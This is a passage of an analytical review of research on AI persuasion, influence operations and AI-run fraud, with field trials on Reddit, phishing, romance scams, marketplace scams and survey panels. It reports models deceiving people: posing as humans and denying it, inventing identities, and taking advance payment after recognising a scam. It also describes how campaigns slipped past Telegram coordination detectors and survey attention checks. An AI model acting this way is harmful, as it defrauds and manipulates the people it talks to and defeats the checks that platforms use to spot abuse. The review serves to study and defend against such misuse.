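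Overall, 81% of those claims were accurate, but accuracy for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions called for facts. A model with every setting chosen for persuasion would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than the others in all three countries, despite instructions to stick to facts.

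Making false claims doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce a lot of evidence quickly may run short of true claims. This is slightly reassuring, since an honest campaigner has no persuasive reason to prefer lies, but a campaigner who only wants to win will still end up spreading inaccurate claims.

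Researchers disagree about how much conversation adds to AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, a difference of about 3 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailoring nor interaction was clearly more persuasive than a generic message, but a smaller experiment than Hackenburg's could easily miss a 3-point difference. The two teams agree that tailoring adds little.

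### Models against trained persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed up the earlier study with newer models and compared them with skilled people. The two research teams share several members, so this is not an independent replication. The four experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants did not know whether they were writing to a person or a model, and the control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

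The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. The models still beat them by 4.6 points and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the model raised 21 pence more per person and the canvassers about 7 pence more.

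Speed explains much of the gap. The models sent 294 words almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the models only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The experiment's rules also slowed the debaters, who could not paste in text and had to wait for their partner's reply before typing. A human operator with prepared answers would do better than these debaters.

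Participants were poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether the participant felt the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their views again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered about political issues, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. When participants in the charity experiment received a new bonus, the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

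A single conversation long before an election would therefore probably achieve little. But an AI swarm could keep talking to the same people for months. None of these experiments tested whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen an effect, or whether people tire of them.

### Paid participants and passing readers

In the 2025 experiments, participants could collect their fee after two exchanges with the model, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues took this as a sign that people found the discussions engaging, and it does show that money alone did not keep them there. But these participants had set aside time for a survey, and nothing else on the page competed for their attention. Someone scrolling through a feed has not set aside time for a conversation and can leave almost immediately.

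The study's figures imply that the 200-word message moved opinion by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. If 100,000 people read the message but only 10,000 finished the conversation, the message would move opinion about seven times as much in total. This comparison overstates both effects, because participants in both groups were paid for their attention.

Hundreds of millions of people consult general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics, and some give them their full attention without being paid to. These conversations resemble the experiments more closely than anything on social media does. The company that runs the chatbot controls what it argues for, so this kind of influence doesn't require fake accounts or a swarm.

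### A simulated influence operation

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could organise a campaign themselves. They built a small imitation of X with 50 agents, all running on the same open-weight model. Ten were operatives instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter accounts in the 2020 US election. Half leaned towards the campaign's side and half against it.

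Over 50 rounds, each agent saw a feed and could post, comment, reshare or follow. Half of the feed came from accounts the agent followed and half from random others. The researchers ran each of three versions three times. In the first, the operatives shared a goal but did not know who their teammates were. In the second, they had a list of teammates. In the third, they also met every five rounds to review their results and propose tactics, and a separate agent turned the proposals into a shared plan.

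| Average over three runs | Shared goal only | Known teammates | Known teammates and shared planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operatives' reshares that went to other operatives' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Operatives' comments that went to other operatives | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Original posts with the campaign's hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Reshares by ordinary users per operative's post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
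| Comments by ordinary users per operative's post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Knowing who their teammates were made the operatives support one another nearly as much as regular planning did. Planning helped more with ordinary users, who reshared more posts but did not comment more. The operatives' audience became no more diverse.

Much of the clustering appeared even when the operatives did not know who their teammates were. In that condition, 82% of their reshares went to one another, compared with about 18% if they had picked accounts at random. This was presumably because they were all looking for posts that promoted the same candidate. The result suggests that cutting communications between a campaign's members may not be enough to stop it.

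Orlando and colleagues describe the coordination as emergent and write that the agents had no coordination guidelines. But according to their appendix, the prompt for the second version added "explicit instructions for coordination". Some of the change may come from an instruction to cooperate rather than from the list of names. The simulation is also very small, and its ten operatives make up a fifth of the population, a far larger share than most real campaigns could achieve.

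### Finding a campaign on Telegram

It is hard to test whether platforms could find such a campaign, because researchers rarely know which real accounts are secretly working together and so cannot tell how many a detector misses. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) avoided this problem by adding fictional campaigns to 1.07 million real messages from 195 public Telegram channels. Most of the channels were chosen for their coverage of the Israel–Gaza and Iran–Israel conflicts. Each campaign had 5 to 20 channels, and a model wrote ordinary news posts for them as cover. They posted nothing to Telegram. They then ran five kinds of detector.

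| What the detector looks for | What it caught | How a campaign escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | Each channel reworded the message |
| Shared links | Posts with the same link | The campaign left out links |
| Simultaneous posting | Channels that posted within five minutes of each other | The channels spread their posts over six hours |
| Similar wording | Many reworded posts | The campaign was small or used no distinctive names |
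| Similar meaning, including across languages | Every campaign with four posts per channel a day | Each channel posted the message only once a day |

Schroeder and colleagues predicted that AI-run accounts could get past detectors that look for synchrony. These results support that prediction, and the evasion took only rewording and patience. But the detector that compares meaning did very well against campaigns that posted often. To escape it, an operator has to post less, which loses some of the volume that made AI attractive.

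Quiet campaigns are hard to detect without also flagging ordinary channels. In the hardest case, a detector setting that caught 80% of the campaign's channels also flagged 16.6% of the ordinary ones. With 10 campaign channels among about 195 ordinary ones, it would flag 8 channels correctly and about 32 wrongly. The detector wrongly flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran's side, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same official sources can look coordinated because their posts are similar.

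Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram, the "twin" of the title, in which a model ran 100 channels based on real ones. It followed the daily rise and fall of attention to the conflict fairly well. But when war broke out between Iran and Israel in June 2025, posting about the conflict rose only 3-fold in the main version of the simulation, compared with 10.6-fold in reality. Every detector failed inside the twin. The simulated channels' posts were so similar that, by the researchers' measure, the background was about 40 times more uniform than the real one. Campaign channels also published more cover posts in the simulation, which diluted the signal.

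That failure is better evidence about simulations than about Telegram. It also casts some doubt on Orlando and colleagues' results, because all of their agents, both operatives and ordinary users, ran on one model and may have agreed too easily. But real platforms could start to look more like the twin if people let models write more of their posts.

### A contest between student teams

Human operators add ingenuity that a simulation lacks. *On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a four-week contest in which 108 student teams from 18 Australian universities tried to swing a fictional presidential election. Each team could run up to 40 bots on a purpose-built social network, where the voters were 4,000 AI citizens with their own opinions and political leanings. The bots produced 7,068,206 posts, which was about 60% of everything on the platform and roughly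 63 a day for every citizen.

Teams earned points when citizens changed their views and when posts attracted likes and reposts. Vassar and colleagues say that most teams chose volume over subtle influence, which they attribute to the points awarded for likes. The points for changed views encouraged volume too. Whenever a citizen changed an opinion, every team whose posts that citizen had recently seen got credit, so teams gained by reaching as many citizens as possible. Seven of the 44 survey responses about strategy explicitly described abandoning subtlety for spam. The contest is a small example of how amplification can turn into flooding when the rewards favour it.

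The organisers do not report whether the bots changed the election result. Such a finding would have been hard to interpret, because the organisers' software determined how likely a citizen was to change its mind after reading a post. When respondents were asked about distinguishing rival teams' bots from the AI citizens, 27% said they had difficulty, 32% gave a neutral answer and 40% thought they could tell. The organisers report that 59% could not distinguish them, but that figure includes the neutral answers. Both the bots and the citizens were machines, so the answers are little evidence of whether people can recognise a bot among humans.

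The more useful finding may be that students surveyed after the contest reported less guilt and regret about spreading misinformation than those surveyed before it. Only 83 students answered the second survey, compared with 256 for the first. Half of the participants who answered said that building a bot was easy, although most had a technical background.

### Apparent consensus

Schroeder and colleagues' central worry is false consensus, and the swarm argument depends most on its ability to change minds. To test this effect directly, researchers would have to show people the same claim the same number of times, either from one account or from many seemingly independent ones. None of the persuasion experiments did this. They measured how well one speaker argues, so they provide no direct evidence about the effect of false consensus.

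Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that a case is strong, but their data cannot distinguish this from other explanations, such as a greater chance of including the one argument that works. In Orlando and colleagues' simulation, more than 80% of the sympathetic users adopted the hashtag after seeing no more than ten of the operatives' posts with it, while opponents needed more. In the simulated Telegram, between 10 and 15 ordinary channels in each run began restating a campaign's story in their own words once some of them could see its posts, but none did when the campaign had no followers. Neither simulation compared many accounts with one equally busy account, so they cannot show whether the number of accounts mattered. A model that imitates a person may also follow the crowd because its training data describes people doing so.

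Older psychology experiments give the idea more support. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people often gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after everyone else in the room had given it. But some said afterwards that they had gone along without believing the answer. Asch's participants also faced the group in person, and strangers' accounts in a feed may exert much less pressure.

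### Reach, competition and platform response

In these studies, an experimenter delivers the message to every participant, so they cannot show how many people a campaign would reach. Data from real platforms suggest that reach varies a great deal. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) examined how 49,331 posts spread on Twitter during the 2019 UK election and found that coordinated accounts had limited influence. It then used maps of who had retweeted whom in state-backed campaigns from several countries to simulate how posts would spread from the operators' accounts. Several campaigns did as well as, or better than, the same number of well-connected accounts would have. The simulations show how well placed the accounts were to spread posts, but not how many people they persuaded.

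Most of the persuasion experiments also lacked competition, because each participant heard from only one side. Lin and colleagues' chatbots moved some people towards Harris and others towards Trump, so if both campaigns had used equally persuasive chatbots on the same voters, much of the effect might have cancelled out. Those voters would still have heard the chatbots' inaccurate claims, and could have ended up about as divided as before but worse informed.

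The studies also leave out most of what a platform would do in response. TeleTwin's detectors rank channels, but nobody removes the suspicious ones, and the campaigns do not adapt. The student contest had no defensive phase, and its teams could control their bots through an official interface. A real operator has to open accounts, pass identity checks and replace whatever the platform blocks. Hackenburg and colleagues put such limits on access first among the barriers that could slow AI persuasion, however good the models become at arguing.

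## Field trials of AI posing as people

In a field trial, a model deals with people or services that take it for a human. Field trials come closer to real abuse than the persuasion experiments, whose participants knew they were in a study and had set aside time for it. They also require researchers to deceive somebody, which limits what an ethics board will allow. The Reddit users in the largest trial had not agreed to take part. The people in the phishing and romance-scam trials had signed up for a study but did not know what it was testing. Two other studies, on marketplace fraud and survey fraud, had no human targets, so they show what models can do and what it costs, but not how people would react.

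### Persuasion on Reddit

The Reddit forum r/changemyview has nearly four million members. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a symbol called a delta to comments that make them reconsider. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used several accounts to reply to 1,061 of these posts without disclosing that AI models had written the replies. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 1,783 comments.

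The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), compares three kinds of AI reply. Generic replies were written from the post alone. Personalised replies also drew on the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's history. Replies in the forum's own style came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17%, and replies in the forum's style 9%, compared with about 3% for human comments. The small gap between personalised and generic replies fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that tailoring adds little.

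These rates leave out 583 posts that users later deleted, more than half of the total. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the rates are too high. But the models' replies received roughly 70 deltas on the remaining 478 posts. Even if the deleted posts had produced none, the success rate across all posts would have been about 7%, more than twice the human rate.

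The human figure is also an average over everyone who commented, whereas software picked each AI reply from 16 candidates. A few frequent commenters did as well as the models. The draft paper places the personalised replies in the 99th percentile of these users.

The models had another advantage because they could claim to be anyone. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The draft does not separate the effect of invented experience from the effect of good arguments, so the results don't show that models argue six times better than people. They are still relevant to abuse, because a real operator would lie in the same way.

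People come to r/changemyview to have their opinions challenged, so the same comments would probably persuade fewer people elsewhere. A delta also doesn't show whether the change of mind lasted. But the AI replies had to compete with human ones for the poster's attention, unlike the messages in the paid experiments. According to the draft, no user suggested that AI might have written the comments.

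The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and a researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content before it appeared. The researchers told the forum's moderators only afterwards. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reproduces a statement in which they called the setting ethical because people there ask for arguments against their views. The moderators alerted the forum's users in late April 2025. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the moderators described the experiment as "psychological manipulation". Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal action, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

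The researchers argued that their findings would help people defend themselves against AI manipulation, and the ethics committee also considered the data important. The moderators feared that publication would encourage more such experiments. The team eventually decided not to publish, The Decoder reports. It did so because of the backlash over consent, not because anyone had found an error in the numbers. Without a full paper, other researchers can check only a short draft by unnamed authors.

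### Phishing emails

A phishing email is made to look as if it comes from a trustworthy sender so that the recipient will click a link or hand over a password. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 people they had recruited around universities. The participants expected targeted marketing and received a full explanation afterwards.

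| Email | Recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human help | 56% |

A year earlier, models had needed human help to match experts. In this 2024 trial, an AI tool searched the web for information about each recipient, and 88% of the profiles it produced were accurate and useful. But each group had only about 25 people, so any of the higher rates could be off by nearly 20 percentage points in either direction. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. The experts might have done better if they had researched each recipient, but doing that for thousands of people would cost far more than using a model.

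Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, followed this with a trial on 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club in California. The volunteers had agreed to take part in a behavioural study on emails, and each received between one and three AI-written phishing emails. Twelve of them (11%) clicked a link, a rate of 4.5% across the 268 emails. The paper calls these people "compromised", but the link only took them to a page that explained the study and asked some questions, and nobody lost money or gave away a password.

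Differences between the trials could explain the fall from 54% to 11%, so it does not mean that AI phishing had become less effective or that older people are harder to fool. The tool in the first trial had researched each recipient, while the emails in the second came from templates. The volunteers may also have been more cautious than usual, because they knew about the study and received several emails within days.

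A bigger problem is that the second trial had no comparison group. With 108 people, the true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 18%, and ordinary spam had a 12% click rate in the earlier trial, though with very different recipients. The second trial therefore shows that AI-written phishing can fool some older people, but not that it fools more of them than the phishing they already receive. Emails from Meta's model led to 8 of the 12 clicks, but the numbers are too small to rank the models.

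One of the 12, a retired physician aged 85, reported nearly losing money in a recent real phishing scam, which failed because the bank declined the transaction. A click is only one step towards a loss, and neither trial could measure how often the later steps succeed. Some studies do not measure even clicks. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) had people rate AI-written emails because testing them on real targets would raise substantial ethical concerns.

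### A week of friendship

Romance scams take longer than phishing because the fraudster befriends a stranger over weeks or months before steering them towards a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could do the befriending. For seven days, 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, spent at least 15 minutes a day messaging each of two partners on WhatsApp. They had been told the study was about how people form relationships online and believed both partners were human. One was a trained member of the university's staff, and the other was an AI agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Both followed a similar plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic.

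On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of volunteers (10 people) and the human partner persuaded 18% (4 people). Volunteers also reported trusting the agent more than the human (p = 0.007, meaning a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time if there were no real difference). They sent the agent between 70% and 80% of all their messages.

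The result for trust is statistically stronger than the one for app installs, where 10 people installed the agent's app and 4 installed the human's. The same 22 people dealt with both partners, so the significance of that difference depends on how many installed both apps, which the paper does not report. The difference passes the usual 5% test only if all four who installed the human's app also installed the agent's. If one of them didn't, the p-value is about 0.07. The partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some people may simply have preferred the productivity tool.

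Volunteers praised the agent as an attentive listener. The human operators it outperformed had six hours of training and no experience as professional fraudsters, as Gressel and colleagues acknowledge. The study therefore shows only that the agent did better than these particular staff members.

Some volunteers briefly suspected the agent during the week but accepted its denials or excuses. When the researchers revealed afterwards that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, and it is easier to choose between two partners than to become suspicious unprompted. But their accuracy also suggests that the conversations contained clues. A warning beforehand might have helped people notice them, though the trial did not test this.

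The ethics board approved the deception because it judged the risks no greater than those of everyday online messaging. Staff read the chats twice a day, and volunteers could have their data deleted at the end. Nobody showed signs of distress, but one person said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." The risk of such reactions may help explain why the researchers limited the trial to a week and kept money out of it. The trial also left out the first approach to a stranger, when most real targets stop replying, because the volunteers had agreed to chat every day.

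A platform or AI company would have trouble spotting such a conversation from its content, because the early stages of a romance scam look like ordinary friendship until somebody mentions money. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 artificial romance-scam dialogues through filters from Meta, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's filter flagged the most, 18.8%, but every message that the three filters flagged was harmless.

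### Marketplace fraud between models

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) avoided deceiving people by having models play both seller and buyer. It simulated a common fraud on buy-and-sell sites, in which a seller offers furniture for free, charges a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Ten models each played the seller in 120 conversations, with four types of buyer ranging from trusting to suspicious. The buyer agreed to pay in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), though no money changed hands.

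The 61% comes from a simulation, so it does not estimate how many real people would pay. The simulated buyers had instructions to want the furniture and to be willing to pay for delivery. Each model also played its own buyers, so the result could come from either a gullible buyer or a skilful seller.

The study is better evidence of whether models will take part in fraud at all. The seller's instructions contained no tricks for getting around safety training, but they did not call the scheme a scam. Grok 4.7 refused every time. Claude Opus 5.5 usually let the buyer pay on delivery, but took an advance payment in 25 of its 120 conversations, compared with 104 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In 133 conversations, the seller identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages but still took the payment. Counting only refusals would miss much of this variation, because several models protected the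 buyer without ever refusing.

Only the most suspicious buyer, who wanted evidence that the seller was a real, traceable person, was hard to convince. That buyer paid in 21% of the conversations in which the seller stayed in role. Some sellers invented a name and phone number, so details that a stranger gives in a chat are poor protection.

Squire's costs matter more for large-scale fraud than the success rate does. The models for both sides of a conversation cost at most 1.5 cents in total, so 1,000 conversations would cost at most $15. The smallest advance payment was $35, so a fraudster who succeeded with only one person in 1,000 would still cover the cost of the models. The parts of the fraud that the study left out remain expensive, such as getting a marketplace account that survives moderation, a listing that people see, and a way to receive the money and keep it.

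### False answers in online surveys

Many polls and academic studies use online panels, pools of people who answer surveys for small payments. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that answers as an invented person with a consistent age, income, education and home state. Survey firms use attention checks to catch bots and careless people. The agent took 20 of these checks 300 times each and failed 10 of the 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%.

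Adding a single instruction to favour the Republicans raised the agent's support for their candidate in a hypothetical 2028 election from 38% to 97%, while an instruction to favour the Democrats lowered it to 1%. The agent's stated party affiliation hardly changed, so a pollster who checked only the sample's party balance would notice nothing odd.

The number of false answers needed to reverse a poll follows from simple arithmetic. If n people answer and one candidate leads by a share L of the sample, that candidate is ahead by L × n people. Adding k false answers for the other candidate reverses the lead when

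k > L × n

In a poll of 1,600 people split 50.5% to 49.5%, the leader is 16 people ahead, so 17 false answers for the trailing candidate would change who is ahead. Westwood did this calculation for seven national polls, averaging 1,599 respondents, from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Between 10 and 52 false answers would have changed who was ahead. In a poll of average size, that means leads of roughly 0.6 to 3 points.

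A reversal this small would still be within the margin of error, so a careful reader would call the race a tie both before and after it. Westwood estimates that 55 to 97 false answers would have pushed the new lead outside the margin, but the number depends on which margin one uses. In the 1,600-person example, 56 false answers would push the new lead past the margin for one candidate's share, about 2.4 points. The margin for the gap between the two candidates is about twice as large, and exceeding it would take nearly 100 false answers.

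The attacker would also need accounts on the panel, and the pollster would have to select them. If the pollster samples at random, about 1% of the panel must be fake for 17 fake members to appear among 1,600 real ones, or roughly 1,000 accounts on a panel of 100,000 people. Westwood notes that pollsters who choose people by home address or random telephone number are probably safe from this method.

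Westwood never entered the agent in a real survey panel. To save time, most of the trials gave questions directly to the model instead of having the agent work through a live survey page, although a demonstration on the survey website Qualtrics showed that the agent could do so. The study therefore deceived no pollster, and it measured a capability, not how often anyone uses it.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents on seven survey platforms. They first tried out detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept five that AI agents often failed but people rarely did. Among those people, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On the platforms, the share of respondents failing at least one ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

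Some of those who failed were people rather than AI agents, since people who look up answers or paste in text can fail the same tests. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that older research found many apparent bots were people abroad who filled in surveys for money. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accuse Westwood of overstating the danger and conflating different risks. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but Zhang and colleagues' low figure for Prolific gives the criticism some support.

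The new tests also weaken Westwood's claim that detection had become obsolete. They caught every agent that ran on its own with an improved version of Westwood's instructions, and all six that independent experts had designed without seeing the survey. When a person helped them, the commercial agents ChatGPT Atlas and Manus got through in a third and about 3% of their runs, respectively. Only one agent was never caught, and its designer had known the tests and practised against them. That agent cost $6.23 per survey, more than the $1 participants earned.

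At $6.23 per answer, nobody would use the agent to earn money from surveys. But seventeen answers would cost about $106, which is trivial for a political campaign or a foreign government that wants to change a poll. Keeping the tests secret and checking who opens panel accounts would be a much more serious obstacle than the cost of the model.

### Which steps the models took over

| Study | What the models did | What people still did |
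|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Wrote the replies and chose the best draft | Supplied the accounts and reviewed every comment |
| Phishing, 2024 | Researched each recipient and wrote the email | Recruited the recipients and gave the tool their affiliation and field |
| Phishing, 2025 | Wrote the emails | Recruited the recipients |
| Romance scam | Kept up a week of conversation and made the final request | Recruited the volunteers, planned the approach and monitored the chats |
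| Marketplace fraud | Held the whole conversation up to payment | Wrote the seller's instructions; nobody listed any goods or moved any money |
| Surveys | Answered as a consistent invented person | Set up the surveys; nobody joined a panel |

The models did the writing and talking in every study. Some of the remaining human work only protected participants, such as reviewing each Reddit comment for harm and reading chats twice a day for signs of distress. A criminal would not do these checks, so real operations could use less labour than the trials did.

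Other human work in these trials would be harder to do without. The phishing and romance-scam researchers recruited people who had agreed to receive messages, whereas a fraudster has to find targets and get past spam filters. Even the ordinary spam in the 2024 trial needed rewriting before email programs would let it through. Only the Reddit researchers reached people who had not volunteered, and they did so on a forum where users welcome arguments from strangers.

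No study tested the theft itself. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that in real scam networks, senior staff take over when it is time to extract the money, because a mistake then could waste weeks of work. If that division of labour continues, models would bring many more victims to the same few senior staff, and the fraud would then be limited by how many victims those staff can handle and how much money they can move.

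## Measurements of AI content and overloaded reviewers

Flooding does harm when machine-made content takes up more attention or reviewing time than people can spare. Counting AI-made posts or songs is therefore not enough to measure the harm. A service can receive millions of songs that nobody plays, while a few extra reports a day can overwhelm a small team that has to read each one.

### Correcting a detector's count

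Nobody can find out by hand who wrote a million posts, so researchers use detectors, programs that look for statistical traces of AI. Detectors miss some AI posts and flag some human ones. Let p be the true share of AI posts, s the detector's hit rate (the share of AI posts it flags) and f its false-alarm rate (the share of human posts it flags). The share of all posts that it flags, q, is then

q = ps + (1 − p)f

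and solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose 2% of 10,000 posts are AI-made, and the detector has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 190 of the 200 AI posts and 98 of the 9,800 human ones, so about a third of the flagged posts (98 of 288) are human. The formula gives the correct AI share, since (0.0288 − 0.01) / 0.94 is 2%, but it doesn't identify which flagged posts are human. That hardly matters to a researcher who only wants the overall share, but it matters a lot to someone whose post a platform removes by mistake. The proportion of flagged posts that are human falls as AI content becomes more common. If half the posts were AI-made, it would be only about 1%.

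The false-alarm rate, f, is hard to know, and vendors usually estimate it from their own tests. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, used a better method. It ran a detector on 490,000 English-language web pages from archive snapshots taken between January 2021 and July 2026. The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Hardly any of those can have been AI-written, so 1% is close to a real false-alarm rate. In July 2026 it flagged 10% of pages. The true share of AI-written pages would be 9.6% if the detector's hit rate were 95%, and 13% if it were only 70%.

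Applying one false-alarm rate to every kind of text can give wrong estimates. In early 2026 the detector flagged 0.76% of .gov pages, so subtracting a 1% false-alarm rate gives a negative share of AI text. Before ChatGPT it flagged about 0.3% of .gov pages, so its false-alarm rate for official prose seems to be lower than 1%. The rate may also rise over time, because people who read a lot of AI text may start to write like it.

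The study found signs of AI in 35% of pages published since ChatGPT's release. That figure covers only pages with a publication date. Only 10% to 15% of pages have one, and Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random sample. The figure also includes human writing that AI had substantially edited, and it probably misses much of the content behind logins, including a good deal of social media.

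### Songs uploaded and songs played

The French music service Deezer can compare how much AI music is uploaded with how much is played, because it runs an AI detector on its catalogue and counts plays. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days in June. In August 2025 the figure was nearly 30,000 a day, or about 20% of uploads, according to Michigan Public (2025). Deezer repeated the 90,000 figure on 13 October 2026, and Engadget's *Deezer will let listeners completely filter out AI music* (2026) puts the total so far at more than 42 million tracks.

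AI tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer. In 2025, up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue. Fraudsters upload tracks and have automated accounts play them to collect royalties. Deezer withholds the royalties when it detects the fraud. If 85% of streams of AI tracks are still fraudulent, genuine listening to these tracks makes up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

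The same figures show that most streaming fraud used music that was not AI-generated. Unless AI tracks had a larger share of streams in 2025 than they do now, their fraudulent plays made up at most 2.6% of all streams, about a third of the 8% that were fraudulent.

Deezer says its detector misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. If uploads were split evenly between AI and human tracks, it would wrongly flag fewer than ten tracks a day. However, Deezer produced these figures itself, and it sells the detector. The tool is strongest on well-known generators such as Suno and Udio, so it may do worse on music from others.

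Deezer removes AI music from its recommendations and playlists, so the 1% to 3% partly reflects how well that works and doesn't show that listeners ignore AI music when left to themselves. Reuters' *Deezer to launch AI music filter* gives a hint of exposure on other services. Among more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their library. In a separate survey, 74% of streaming users believed they had none in their playlists. Most people who have such a track apparently don't know it, though one track in a library of hundreds is not much exposure.

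### Posts on LinkedIn and elsewhere

Pangram, the company whose open detector Pew used, has published figures for social media. It scanned more than a million posts between April and June 2026 and counted those that its commercial detector judged fully AI-generated. The Decoder gives the results:

| Platform | Posts of 50–250 words | Posts of more than 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
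| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

The posts came from Pangram's browser extension, which checks what its users have on their screens. The figures are therefore closer to a measure of what people see than of what is posted, but these users all chose to install an AI detector and may follow unusual accounts. Pangram's *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* reports that two-thirds of all flagged posts came from LinkedIn, a share that partly depends on how much time these users spend there. 404 Media reports that original posts on LinkedIn and Reddit were far more likely to be AI-generated than the comments beneath them.

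Pangram claims a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. If that is right, false alarms explain almost none of LinkedIn's 41%, and missed AI posts would push the true share a little higher. But the *LinkedIn AI Content Study* by Originality.ai, another detector company, classified 81.2% of 5,000 public posts from July 2026 as "Likely AI". It used a different detector, chose posts on nine topics and set a minimum of 100 words. It might also count a post that a person drafted and a model polished as "Likely AI", even though the post isn't fully AI-generated. Each number should be quoted with its definition, and I would not average them.

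AI text can be common without causing much harm. Someone who has a model tidy up a job announcement, for example, still endorses what it says. Fortune (2026) reports that LinkedIn, by its own figures, blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts a day. These attempts are closer to abuse, but readers never see the blocked comments.

### Bots on X and in web traffic

The most widely quoted estimate of the share of bots on X comes from tweets that are at least five years old. In *What is a Social Media Bot?*, Ng and Carley (2025) ran a detector called BotHunter on about 200 million accounts that had tweeted about seven events between 2018 and 2021, including elections, the pandemic and two superhero films. On average, it classified about 20% of accounts as bots. The highest share was 43%, in the data on the 2020 US election.

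These figures are shares of accounts, not of posts or of what people read. In the same data, bots made up only about 7% of the accounts that an average human user exchanged replies, mentions or retweets with. The sample covers people who tweeted about major events, and elections attract bot operators, so the 43% figure does not estimate the share of bots on the whole platform.

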